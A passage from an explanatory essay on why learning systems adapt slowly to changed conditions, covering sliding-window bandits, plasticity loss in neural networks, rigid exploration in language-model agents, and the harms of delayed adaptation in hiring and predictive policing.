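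With a long window, the algorithm stays locked into its old choice after a change, as in the UCB example, until the old zeros leave the window. The resulting loss grows in proportion to the window length, τ. For five options and a million steps, Mendelson and Tadmor's formulas give the following minimum losses.

| Window τ | Loss in a world that never changes | Loss in a world with one change |
|---|---|---|
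| 1,000 | 45,900 | 107 |
| 10,000 | 16,600 | 1,250 |
| 100,000 | 5,300 | 12,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 117,800 |

A designer who doesn't know which world the system will face has to go by the larger figure in each row. That figure is smallest, at roughly 7,300, for a window of about 60,000 steps.

Garivier and Moulines found that sliding-window UCB comes close to the best possible regret, which is of order √T. Their result and this one are both correct, despite appearing to conflict, because they treat the gap between the options differently. Garivier and Moulines keep the gap fixed as T grows, whereas Mendelson and Tadmor let it shrink as the window gets longer. With Garivier and Moulines's window of about 2√(T ln T), the worst-case regret over all gaps grows at least like T^(3/4).

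The practical difference is small for runs of ordinary length. At a million steps, the guarantee that Garivier and Moulines quote for EXP3.S is about 25,000, well above 7,300. By these formulas, sliding-window UCB becomes provably worse only in runs of a billion steps or more.

### Neural networks that stop learning

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, rather than in a separate average for each option. Training adjusts the weights a little after each batch of data. In many experiments, networks become worse and worse at adapting, unlike a dispatcher with a constant learning rate, even though the designers usually set the size of the adjustments directly.

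*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that covers most earlier ones. A previously trained network has lost plasticity if, after training on a new task, its final error is higher than that of a freshly initialised network trained on the same task in the same way.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023), Nikishin, Oh and colleagues saved a game-playing system's policy at regular intervals during training, then trained a network to predict the rewards under each saved policy in turn. A network that started afresh each time could fit every task, but one that carried its weights over took longer and longer to do so, even though the tasks were closely related and earlier learning should have helped.

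Researchers found this problem in several forms before they agreed on a name. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a "primacy bias", in which a system fits its earliest experience too closely. Many systems keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Because the buffer fills gradually, they train on the earliest experience most often. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), 100 initial steps of excessive training harmed one system's performance for hundreds of thousands of later steps. Other researchers focused on units that had stopped responding. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported that DQN and Rainbow, two standard methods, could lose their ability to learn when conditions kept changing. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) argued that earlier work had only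 hinted at the problem in continual learning, and set out to demonstrate it directly.

### The evidence from long training runs

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive tests in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They built a long series of equally difficult tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In each task, a network learned from 1,200 pictures to distinguish two kinds of object, and was then tested on 200 others. Networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

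In another test, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, keeping the old pictures in the training data. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it after 40 kinds, and with all 100 the original network was 5% less accurate than the new one.

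The loss also appeared in networks of very different sizes. On handwritten digits with rearranged pixels, it was worst in networks with 100 units per layer, but even those with 10,000 had some loss. It appeared whether the pixel arrangement changed every 10,000 examples or every million.

Dohare and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk forwards, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A system trained with PPO walked well until the first change and then did worse after each one. When they kept the friction constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. This second failure means that a system can lose its ability to adapt even before conditions change. It is not an example of rigid behaviour, because no change had made the old policy worse.

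### What changes inside the network

Only the network's weights change between the first task and the thousandth, so they must explain its loss of the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied this loss.

A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the total is negative for every example, the unit always outputs 0 and is called dead. Small changes to its incoming weights then make no difference to the error, so training doesn't change them and the unit stays dead. In one setting, up to 25% of units had died after 800 digit tasks. With Adam, the most common training algorithm in deep reinforcement learning, the figure was about 60%.

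The average weight grew steadily. When a network has large weights, its error tends to be very sensitive to some adjustments and barely sensitive to others, so no single step size works well for all of them and learning slows.

Units became redundant as they came to respond in similar ways, which leaves less variety for learning something new. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of a layer's activity along its k-th independent direction. Four equally strong directions have an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

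None of the three explains everything. Dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse without worsening any of these measures. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to identify two causal mechanisms in reinforcement learning. One is that the gradients, the signals used to adjust the network's weights, become weaker. Klein and colleagues still list the mechanisms as a research priority.

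According to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), linear networks do not lose plasticity, even if they have many layers. This narrows the search for what causes plasticity loss. A dispatcher that keeps a table of averages is simpler than a linear network and has no units that could die, but it can still have belief inertia for a million steps.

### Remedies

Some remedies keep the weights small. L2 regularisation pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The ImageNet network kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks with this method, but on the digit tasks it only slowed the loss of learning ability. Shrink and Perturb also shrinks the weights, and adds a little random noise that can reactivate dead units. It almost eliminated the loss of learning ability on the digit tasks, but only with the right amount of noise.

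Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units. It scores each unit by a running average of its output multiplied by the sizes of its outgoing weights:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|.

From time to time, the method gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units are exempt for a while, because they start with the lowest scores and would otherwise be replaced next. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates. With this method, the network that learned 100 kinds of object showed no loss of plasticity.

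Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a continual source of random variation. Their ImageNet result for L2 regularisation fits poorly with this conclusion, because L2 regularisation adds no randomness. Klein and colleagues survey more than 50 remedies and find that general regularisation methods often do better than those designed to preserve plasticity.

The evidence on normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, is mixed. The version that Dohare and colleagues tested helped early on but made the loss worse later. Klein and colleagues cite work in which another version, layer normalisation, stabilised learning when combined with small weights. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained systems on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise. Resetting parts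 of the network worked better without layer normalisation at every level of noise in the observations.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that methods for preserving plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. But in the hardest noisy settings, the main problem was unstable learning. On easier tasks, noise could help preserve plasticity.

### Is it really the network?

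*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the walking robot. PPO adds random noise to the average action μ that the network chooses, such as the force on each joint. The standard deviation of this noise, σ, usually falls during training. Grieco and colleagues argue that this loss of exploration noise causes much of what looks like loss of plasticity.

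PPO adjusts the mean action μ in proportion to (a − μ)/σ², where a is the action taken and σ is the standard deviation of the actions. Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the adjustment is roughly proportional to 1/σ. Under some technical assumptions, Grieco and colleagues prove that the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the function that PPO optimises in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the curvature becomes about 100 times as large, and a step size that was safe at the start can make learning unstable. Measurements on a simulated robot arm, with σ reset every 500 rounds of training, agreed well with both predictions.

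Grieco and colleagues then repeated the walking experiment 100 times and recorded σ. σ collapsed in the runs where performance did. The two remedies that had worked best, L2 regularisation with and without continual backpropagation, also kept σ higher. So they ran ordinary PPO without either remedy, but set σ to the values it had taken under L2 regularisation. Its performance matched that of L2 regularisation. When they switched off the noise and compared the final policies, continual backpropagation earned 20% less reward than the other two. Dohare and colleagues had ranked it first, but they had left the noise on.

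Unstable learning was only part of the problem. When Grieco and colleagues let the exploration noise, σ, fall but reduced the step size in proportion to σ², PPO no longer collapsed. Yet it earned a reward of only a little over 2,000 per episode, compared with about 4,000 for the methods that kept σ higher. PPO's learning was now stable, but with almost no exploration noise it still could not adapt to a new floor.

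Grieco and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach for targets, locked one of its joints, and continued training. With σ reset to its initial value, the arm solved the new task within 100 rounds. It did much worse without the reset. The advantage carried over to a real arm, which scored 0.045 on average over 50 targets with the reset and about −0.01 without it. But they tested only one policy per method on the real arm, so that test gives little information about how much results vary between training runs.

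Grieco and colleagues say that σ alone can fully explain why the remedies work. Their case is strong for the walking robot, because they changed only σ. But σ can't explain every case, since the networks that classified images had no exploration noise and still lost plasticity. Their explanation also differs from the one in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, which attributes the failure to gradients that are too weak rather than too strong. Different systems may fail for different reasons.

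### Telling the causes apart

Designers can find the cause by changing one part of the system at a time. For the dispatcher with a table of averages, they would clear B's record. The next trip on B would then set its average to 1, and the dispatcher would switch after about 100 steps instead of 10,100. Since nothing else changed, the old results must have caused the delay.

A system with a neural network may hold outdated evidence in its replay buffer as well as in its weights. If the buffer holds a million steps and the system samples from it evenly, then 10,000 steps after a change, only 1% of its training data come from the new conditions. To test whether the old data are the obstacle, designers can delete them and leave the network unchanged. If learning recovers, the old data were the obstacle. If it doesn't, but a new network learns quickly from the same data, the old network has lost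 plasticity.

Resetting the whole network is a crude test, because it also erases everything the network has learned. The system then behaves differently for a while, which works as a burst of exploration, so a recovery could have several causes. Nikishin and colleagues designed plasticity injection to avoid this. They freeze the last layers of the network, h, and add two identical copies of a fresh one, h₁ and h₂. The system's prediction becomes

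h(x) + h₁(x) − h₂(x),

and only h₁ continues to learn. At first h₁ and h₂ cancel out, so the system behaves exactly as before. It also has the same number of trainable weights, but those in h₁ are new.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection" tested its method on 57 Atari video games with a variant of DQN. In Phoenix, where the system had stopped improving, injection doubled its final score, which suggests that the network had lost plasticity. In Robotank, where the system was still learning well, injection made no difference.

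In Assault, the system had also stopped improving, but injection did not help. At a score of about 2,800, the game enters a new phase that requires a previously useless action. The system hardly tried that action, so a more plastic network had nothing new to learn from. Nikishin and colleagues used only three runs per game, and they call the loss of plasticity only their best interpretation of the other results.

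Resetting only the exploration noise, as Grieco and colleagues did with the robot arm, leaves the network and the data unchanged. If the system then recovers, the reason is still unclear, because more noise gives it more varied trials and also makes its learning more stable. To tell which effect mattered, designers could record the trials made with the higher noise and train the old network and a fresh one on them. If only the fresh network learns the new task, the old one has lost plasticity. If both learn it equally well, the system had lacked informative trials.

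## Language models and agents that keep to an old strategy

A language model is a neural network that produces text one short piece at a time, based on the text so far. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with a program that carries out its actions and adds the results to the text. Suppose such an agent replaces the dispatcher. At each step it gets the list of routes and a record of past trips, and writes the name of a route. It can use general knowledge about roadworks and timetables that a table of averages doesn't contain, but it still observes only the rewards from the routes it picks.

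### Where an agent can adapt

Developers usually stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it, so the weights alone do not meet the condition that the learner must still be able to learn.

The agent can still adapt through its **context**, the text the model receives before each action. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys research on this kind of learning and writes the policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where a is the action, o the current observation, C the context and θ the weights. Since θ stays fixed, only a change in C can make the agent act differently given the same observation.

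In a stable world, a longer context usually gives the agent more evidence. After a change, the old part of the record can mislead the agent, though it becomes useful again if the old conditions return. The agent therefore has to work out which parts of its context still describe the world. Belief inertia can arise here, because two hundred 0s for route B may outweigh a few recent 1s. How much each result counts depends on what the model learned in training, rather than on a fixed formula as in an average.

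Context space is also limited, so a program has to select, retrieve or summarise past results. If it leaves out the latest trips on B, the agent cannot respond to them. Run and Ding point out that many current evaluations test agents on new tasks or with longer prompts, which does not by itself show whether the agents recover after a change.

**Notes** are files that the agent writes for itself and that remain after its context is cleared. They can make an error last longer. A note that "B never pays" replaces two hundred results with one sentence that doesn't show how many trips it is based on or when they took place. If the agent follows the note, it makes no more trips on B and gets no evidence that the note is wrong.

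**Retraining** puts new experience into the weights, but it takes effect only when developers release the new version. It does not help if the logs contain no trips on B, and loss of plasticity can make the old network slow to learn. Context, notes and retraining will not lead the agent to B if the operator has not given it access.

### Exploration in bandit tasks

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested whether language models explore without being trained to do so (*Can large language models explore in-context?*, 2024). They put the description of a bandit problem and all past results into a model's prompt and let it choose. According to later work, the models did not explore reliably, although some prompts got better results from GPT-4.

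In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined why Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters stop trying new options. Each model played 64 bandit problems, each with 10 options and 50 steps. When the models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, the smallest tried 4 of the 10 options on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 2.5. The models tried hardly any new options after the tenth step because they kept choosing the best of the few they had already tried.

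The smallest model also tended to repeat actions from its history. Schmied and colleagues gave it histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row, and it picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when that action earned a low reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. This bias could be serious for a dispatcher whose record consists almost entirely of trips on A.

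In another experiment, the largest model had to calculate the UCB scores itself and pick the option with the highest score. It identified the right option in 87% of cases. In those cases, it picked that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it picked the best option among those it had already tried. A language model can therefore reach the right conclusion and still act on an old one. A dispatcher with a table of averages cannot fail in this way, because its choice follows automatically from its estimates.

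The most effective remedy was to make the agent try every option once at the start, after which the largest model almost matched UCB. The agent still explores first and then commits, so this would not help the dispatcher if B improved later. The rewards in these problems never changed. Schmied and colleagues also consider 50 steps too few for their problems with 20 options.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose repeatedly between two options, with 200 runs of 100 trials per condition. When both options gave a reward 25% of the time, people divided their choices about equally. The models' choices were also roughly balanced across all runs, but within a run each model usually stuck to one option. At the least random setting, the models chose the same option in at least 80 of the 100 trials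 in 90% to 97% of runs. After a trial without a reward, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9%.

When one option paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models mostly chose the better one and rarely checked the other. The researchers fitted a learning rule to these choices and found learning rates between 0.17 and 0.33, high enough for the estimates to reflect a drop in payoffs within a few trials. But the models' choices were almost deterministic. Nearly all estimates of the parameter that measures this were at 5, the upper limit the researchers had set. At that value, an agent that rates its options at 0.75 and 0 tries the worse one about once in 43 trials.

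Making the output more random was a poor substitute for exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5's total reward fell from 74 to 50, partly because it chose the better option on only 65% of trials instead of 98%.

These results show a tendency, but not rigid behaviour, because the rewards never changed. Keeping to the better option was correct, and when the two options were equal, keeping to one lost no reward. The models also had to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text, and could not reason first. Schmied and colleagues' results suggest that this restriction alone reduces exploration.

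### How training can narrow a model's choices

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This can reduce the variety of the model's output, a problem known as entropy collapse.

A simple model shows how it can happen. Suppose each kind of answer i has a score that determines its probability pᵢ. Standard training changes that score, on average, in proportion to

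pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i and r̄ is the average reward. The factor pᵢ is there because the model learns only from answers it produces.

Say a model solves a type of problem by method A on 60% of attempts and by method B on 10%, and fails on the other 30%. Either method earns a reward of 1, which is 0.3 above the average of 0.7. A's score rises in proportion to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, but B's only in proportion to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so training favours A even though B is just as good. When the failure rate has fallen to 0.3%, B's share has dropped to about 1.6%.

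This drift toward A does no harm while A works. But if a software update breaks A, the model will try B only about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10 before training. An entropy bonus counteracts the drift.

Reinforcement learning can also increase exploration if the task rewards it. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model on bandit problems, the share of options it tried was below its starting level after 10,000 updates but 12% above it after 30,000. An extra reward for each new option the model tried raised the share from 50% to 70%.

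*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports a drawback of similar training. Models that learned to imitate UCB often earned more reward than UCB itself, because they could stop trying an option after a few bad results. This may help when rewards are stable and the run is short, but a dispatcher with this habit would be prone to the hot stove effect and would miss a later improvement in B.

### When the rule changes

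Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure rigidity in people. The participant matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After several correct matches, the matching rule changes without warning.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave this test to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row, and the models could see all their earlier moves. The score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses it took, so two wrong guesses followed by five correct ones would score about 0.71. Eleven people averaged 0.78 without a record of their moves and 0.84 with one.

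When Haznitrama and colleagues described the cards in text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion. When Haznitrama and colleagues used pictures of the cards, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They failed to keep applying it or returned to a rule that the feedback had already excluded.

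Results were worse for Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a test with two options in which the rewards moved from one option to the other partway through. Over 32 runs, Centaur's shift to the newly rewarded option was weak and varied widely. In some runs it kept choosing the old option throughout, although its training data had included a similar task. The paper also found that a simple model that mostly repeats its last choice can predict behaviour in this task reasonably well, so accurate predictions do not show that a model would switch.

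### When a tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a test closer to an agent's ordinary work. The agent had to use three groups of interchangeable tools to schedule meetings. Only one group worked at a time, and tools from the other groups returned a failure message. The working group could change without announcement after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session.

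Ye saved each session at turn 40 and continued it in three ways: with the same group, with an earlier group, and with a group that had not yet worked. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed over the next 25 turns, with 16 runs per model.

| Model | Same group | Earlier group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
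| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst with the new group. MiMo-V2.5 had almost no trouble returning to an earlier group, which suggests that it struggled specifically to try tools that had only ever failed. When the new group took over after turn 65 instead of turn 40, completion fell further for three of the models, to 69% for GPT-5.5, 44% for DeepSeek and 23% for Gemini, but rose to 68% for MiMo. A longer record of failures might explain the decline, as belief inertia would predict. But 16 runs leave a lot of uncertainty, and Ye concludes from a different measure that the length of the history matters little.

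GPT-5.5 did well partly because it called several groups in the same turn. This wastes calls, but it works like a constant exploration rate and finds the working group wherever it is. Ye's main measure takes the share of calls that go to the working group in each stretch after a change and multiplies these shares together. Calling several groups at once lowers this score, so GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14 on average, compared with 0.38 for DeepSeek.

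Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's to 0.74, and neither missed the working tools any more after a change to a new group. The instruction made little difference to MiMo, which went from 0.13 to 0.15, or to Gemini, which went from 0.25 to 0.32.

The instruction suits this test because the old tools fail as soon as conditions change. If the old tools kept working while another group of tools became faster, an agent that followed the instruction would see no failure and have no reason to switch. GPT-5.5 might do worse with the instruction than without it, since it would give up the redundant calls that could have revealed the improvement.

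The description of the tools also affected how widely the agents searched. In other tasks, Ye presented the same groups of tools either as parts of one service or as rival providers. The agents used fewer groups per turn with the rival description in 53 of 64 matched pairs. In a cloud storage task, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five groups to calling about one. A developer who rewords a tool's documentation could therefore change an agent's exploration rate without meaning to.

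### Returning to familiar solutions

An agent may also keep to an old strategy when its instructions state the new conditions outright. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The models were given well-known mathematical problems and puzzles, with a condition changed so that the usual method no longer applied. They could follow the altered instructions, but they tended to override them and return to the familiar solution.

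No exploration is needed here, because the prompt contains all the evidence. The obstacle resembles belief inertia, but the many ordinary versions of the problem in the training data take the place of B's old zeros. Clearing the agent's context would not remove those examples from the training data.

Longer reasoning can nevertheless help a model reconsider. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) studied problems with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned briefly tended to stop early and were too confident that they had found every solution. When asked to reconsider, they rarely corrected an error or found another solution, while models that reasoned at length did both far more often. The two papers are compatible, since longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice a mistake and to fall back on a familiar method.

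### False beliefs in an agent's notes

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learned only by writing notes. They placed 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. They had no assigned task, only a description of themselves as curious and easily bored.

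Each agent ran for 30 hours. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's files. One file recorded events, and another contained knowledge and techniques. At the start of each session, the agent received the whole knowledge file and a short summary of each recorded event.

The researchers then gave each agent four tasks, with one hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 new agents with empty files. Both groups used the same model, so any difference had to come from the notes.

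Experience usually helped. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five cubes, compared with two of the 13 new ones. The island had only enough cubes for two towers, so agents had to discover that they could make more by throwing the rock. Experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point, the Spire, while new agents averaged 3.5.

When the task was to build the tallest possible tower, new and experienced agents did about equally well overall. But two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than the worst result of any new agent. Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders, had wrongly written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead.

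Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this belief from Agent 7's files and ran the original and edited versions five times on each task. Without the belief, Agent 7 built significantly taller towers. Deleting the belief is like clearing B's record in the dispatcher's table. The model and the island stayed the same, so the belief in the files must have been keeping Agent 7 from building taller towers.

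Two similar deletions had specific effects. Agent 2 built six towers on average with its notes on making cubes and two without them, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. Agent 1 had discovered that throwing a block while jumping makes it fly much higher. When the researchers deleted its note on this, the time it needed to get a block onto the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. Yet it got more objects onto the Spire in total, probably because it went back to placing them, a slower but more reliable method that the note, though true, had kept it from using.

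The deletion experiments covered only three agents, which the researchers had selected, and all five runs of each version started from the same notes. The experiments compared these agents on four tasks, so one of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The island's rules also stayed the same. Agent 7's belief was wrong from the start, so its behaviour was a failure of learning and does not meet the definition of rigid behaviour. But a note that was once correct could block new trials in the same way after a change.

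Some agents did correct their notes. Agent 9 had recorded that the rock could not be placed, but later tried again at a greater height and succeeded. Agent 10 wrote that it had mastered juggling two blocks. In a longer test it apparently completed 50 rounds in 2.4 seconds, although a thrown block takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It realised that it had been catching the blocks just after releasing them, rewrote its instructions and repeated the test properly.

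Both corrections began when an agent tried the same action again. Agent 12, by contrast, never recorded how to jump onto platforms or stood on one, either during its 30 hours or in the tests afterwards. The agents also rarely deleted anything, so their files kept growing. Since different agents wrote down different errors, Cloos and colleagues suggest letting them share their findings, which helped the partners in Park and Puranam's simulations.

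### Prompts, weak models or a lasting limit

Much of the evidence supports the view that these failures come from poor prompts or weak models and will soon disappear. The smallest Gemma 2 model tended to copy frequent actions, but the largest mostly did not, and the best models sorted cards as well as people did. In Ye's test, a brief instruction greatly improved the performance of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so both models could already switch strategies.

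But better models and prompts did not solve every problem. The largest Gemma 2 model still favoured options it had already tried, even after calculating that another was the right choice. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite hardly responded to Ye's instruction. Agent 7 ran on a much stronger model than any Gemma 2 model, with a prompt that encouraged curiosity, and still kept its false note. Writing a good prompt also requires foreseeing what kind of change the agent will face.

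In these experiments, how readily an agent switched strategies depended heavily on the model, the wording of its instructions and what it had written down, so the results don't establish a lasting limit of language models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the strongest models tested, and developers have since released stronger ones that may behave differently.

The dispatcher's main problem remains largely untested. In the card-sorting, reversal and tool experiments, the old choice stopped working, so the agent received evidence of the change without having to explore. A closer test would leave the old tool working and improve one that the agent had stopped using. The bandit experiments suggest that some models would miss the improvement, because they rarely tried other options when their current choice was giving high rewards.

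## When slow adaptation becomes a safety problem

Slow adaptation reduces reward, but it is a safety problem only if people come to serious harm before the system adapts. The size of the regret doesn't show whether this has happened. A parcel dispatcher that takes 10,000 steps to find a better route has a large regret even if nobody is harmed, while a system that kills someone during the ten steps it takes to adapt has hardly any.

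### How much harm a delay causes

Let D be the adaptation delay in steps and h the harm per step, compared with the best available alternative. Harm that builds up gradually then comes to about hD. Other harm happens once and cannot be undone. If each step has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss of size L, the expected total harm is about

H ≈ hD + L(1 − (1 − p)^D).

Even a short delay in adapting can do grave harm. Suppose a flood weakens a bridge on route A, so that each crossing has a 1% chance of killing the driver. Trips also become so slow that A's reward falls from 1/2 to 0, while route C gives 1/4. A dispatcher with a constant learning rate of 0.1 stops using A after seven bad trips. By then, the chance of a death is 6.8% (1 − 0.99⁷). If the driver would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the expected loss is 2.7 years of life.

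The dispatcher with plain averages keeps favouring A for about 10,000 steps after B improves. Suppose vans on A pass under bedroom windows and each trip deprives the residents of one minute of sleep in total, while vans on B disturb nobody. The dispatcher takes A on 92% of those steps, so the residents lose about 150 hours of sleep. This delay is more than a thousand times as long as the one at the bridge, but the harm would be less than 1% as large even if an hour of lost sleep counted as much as an hour of lost life.

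Halving the delay halves the gradual harm, but it may barely reduce the chance of an irreversible loss. If each step carries a 1% risk of such a loss, a delay of 500 steps makes it 99% likely, and a delay of 250 steps still makes it 92% likely. Faster adaptation starts to reduce this chance substantially only when the delay is shorter than about 1/p steps, where p is the risk per step. Here that is 100 steps.

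The dispatcher at the bridge also received a warning signal, because slow trips reduced its reward before anyone died. If the damaged bridge were as quick to cross as before, the first evidence of damage would be the accident itself, after 100 crossings on average. No learning rate can prevent the first accident if no earlier result shows that conditions have changed.

### From rigid behaviour to harm

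The argument that rigid behaviour causes harm has four premises:

1. Conditions change so that the policy becomes harmful, or so that a much safer alternative becomes available.
2. The system keeps its policy.
3. Nobody notices and overrides the system in time.
4. The harm occurs before the system adapts or somebody steps in.

In many cases, at least one of these conditions is false. The change may be harmless, as when traffic eased undetected in de la Rosa and colleagues' traffic-signal simulation. The system may switch at once, as a dispatcher would if it received flood warnings and had a rule for them. People may step in, for example if drivers refuse to cross the bridge. Or the harm may come too late to matter. If a program drafts next month's timetable and staff check it before any van leaves, an outdated draft wastes their time but injures nobody.

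The premise that people will notice is the hardest to judge in advance. Drivers will report a shaking bridge, but they have no reason to report that a road they never use has become safer. The following cases differ mainly in whether people notice.

### Hiring without exploration

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two algorithms with a Fortune 500 company's recruiters, who chose applicants for first interviews in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Both algorithms predicted whether an interview would lead to a hire and updated their predictions as new outcomes arrived. One picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The other, a UCB method, added a bonus for applicants whose prospects were more uncertain.

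| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share of women | Interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| UCB algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The table comes from a re-analysis of the company's records. The company did not use either algorithm to choose interviewees, so the hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates. The algorithm without exploration would have tripled the success rate of interviews while cutting the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. A manager who looked only at the success rate would have seen the improvement and missed the drop.

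The table involves no change in conditions, so it doesn't show rigid behaviour. Li and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the quality of Black applicants rose during 2018 while that of all other groups stayed the same. By the end of the year, every interview with a Black applicant would have led to a hire. To see what each algorithm had learned by various dates in 2018, they had its version from each date score the same applicants from early 2019.

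The UCB algorithm quickly began to select more Black applicants, at first because its predictions about them were uncertain and later because their results were good. By the end, it selected almost no one else. The other algorithm also detected the improvement, but much more slowly, because it had rarely selected Black applicants for interviews. In further simulations, the gap between the algorithms was widest when the group that improved was one they had been unlikely to select.

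The main cause of the delay was too little exploration. Both algorithms started from the same old records, so belief inertia alone can't explain why one was slower. The simulated improvement was far more extreme than any real one is likely to be, so the result indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. A wrong rejection is a small harm compared with a death, but it affects a particular applicant, who doesn't get the missed interview when the slower algorithm later adapts.

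### Police patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that uses recorded crime to decide where to send police. Officers mostly discover crime in the places they visit, so the software's decisions affect its future data.

Their mathematical model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, labelled with its area. Each day, the officer draws a ball, visits that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball with the same label goes into the urn.

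When both areas have the same crime rate, their shares of patrols settle at levels that depend on the starting record and early luck, rather than at half each. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every long-run split between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If B has a share y of the balls, the next new ball belongs to B with probability

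0.11y / (0.11y + 0.10(1 − y)),

which is always larger than y. At y = 50% it is 52.4%, and at y = 60% it is 62.3%. B's share therefore tends to grow, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the patrols.

However, the runaway effect can be very slow. By a rough calculation from this formula, an urn that starts with 100 balls for each area would have to grow more than a billionfold before B typically reached 90%. With such similar crime rates, the starting record and early luck matter much more in practice than the runaway effect.

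A simulation based on data from Oakland, California, shows how a skewed starting record can persist. It started with 609 past incidents for the area with the most recorded crime and 7 for a randomly chosen area, so 99% of patrols went to the first area from the beginning. Estimates of drug use suggested that the real difference was much smaller, at 3.69 incidents a day compared with 2.36. The first area should have received 61% of patrols in proportion to these estimates, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. The same happened when the simulation compared the two areas with the most recorded crime, where the proportionate share would have been 56.7%.

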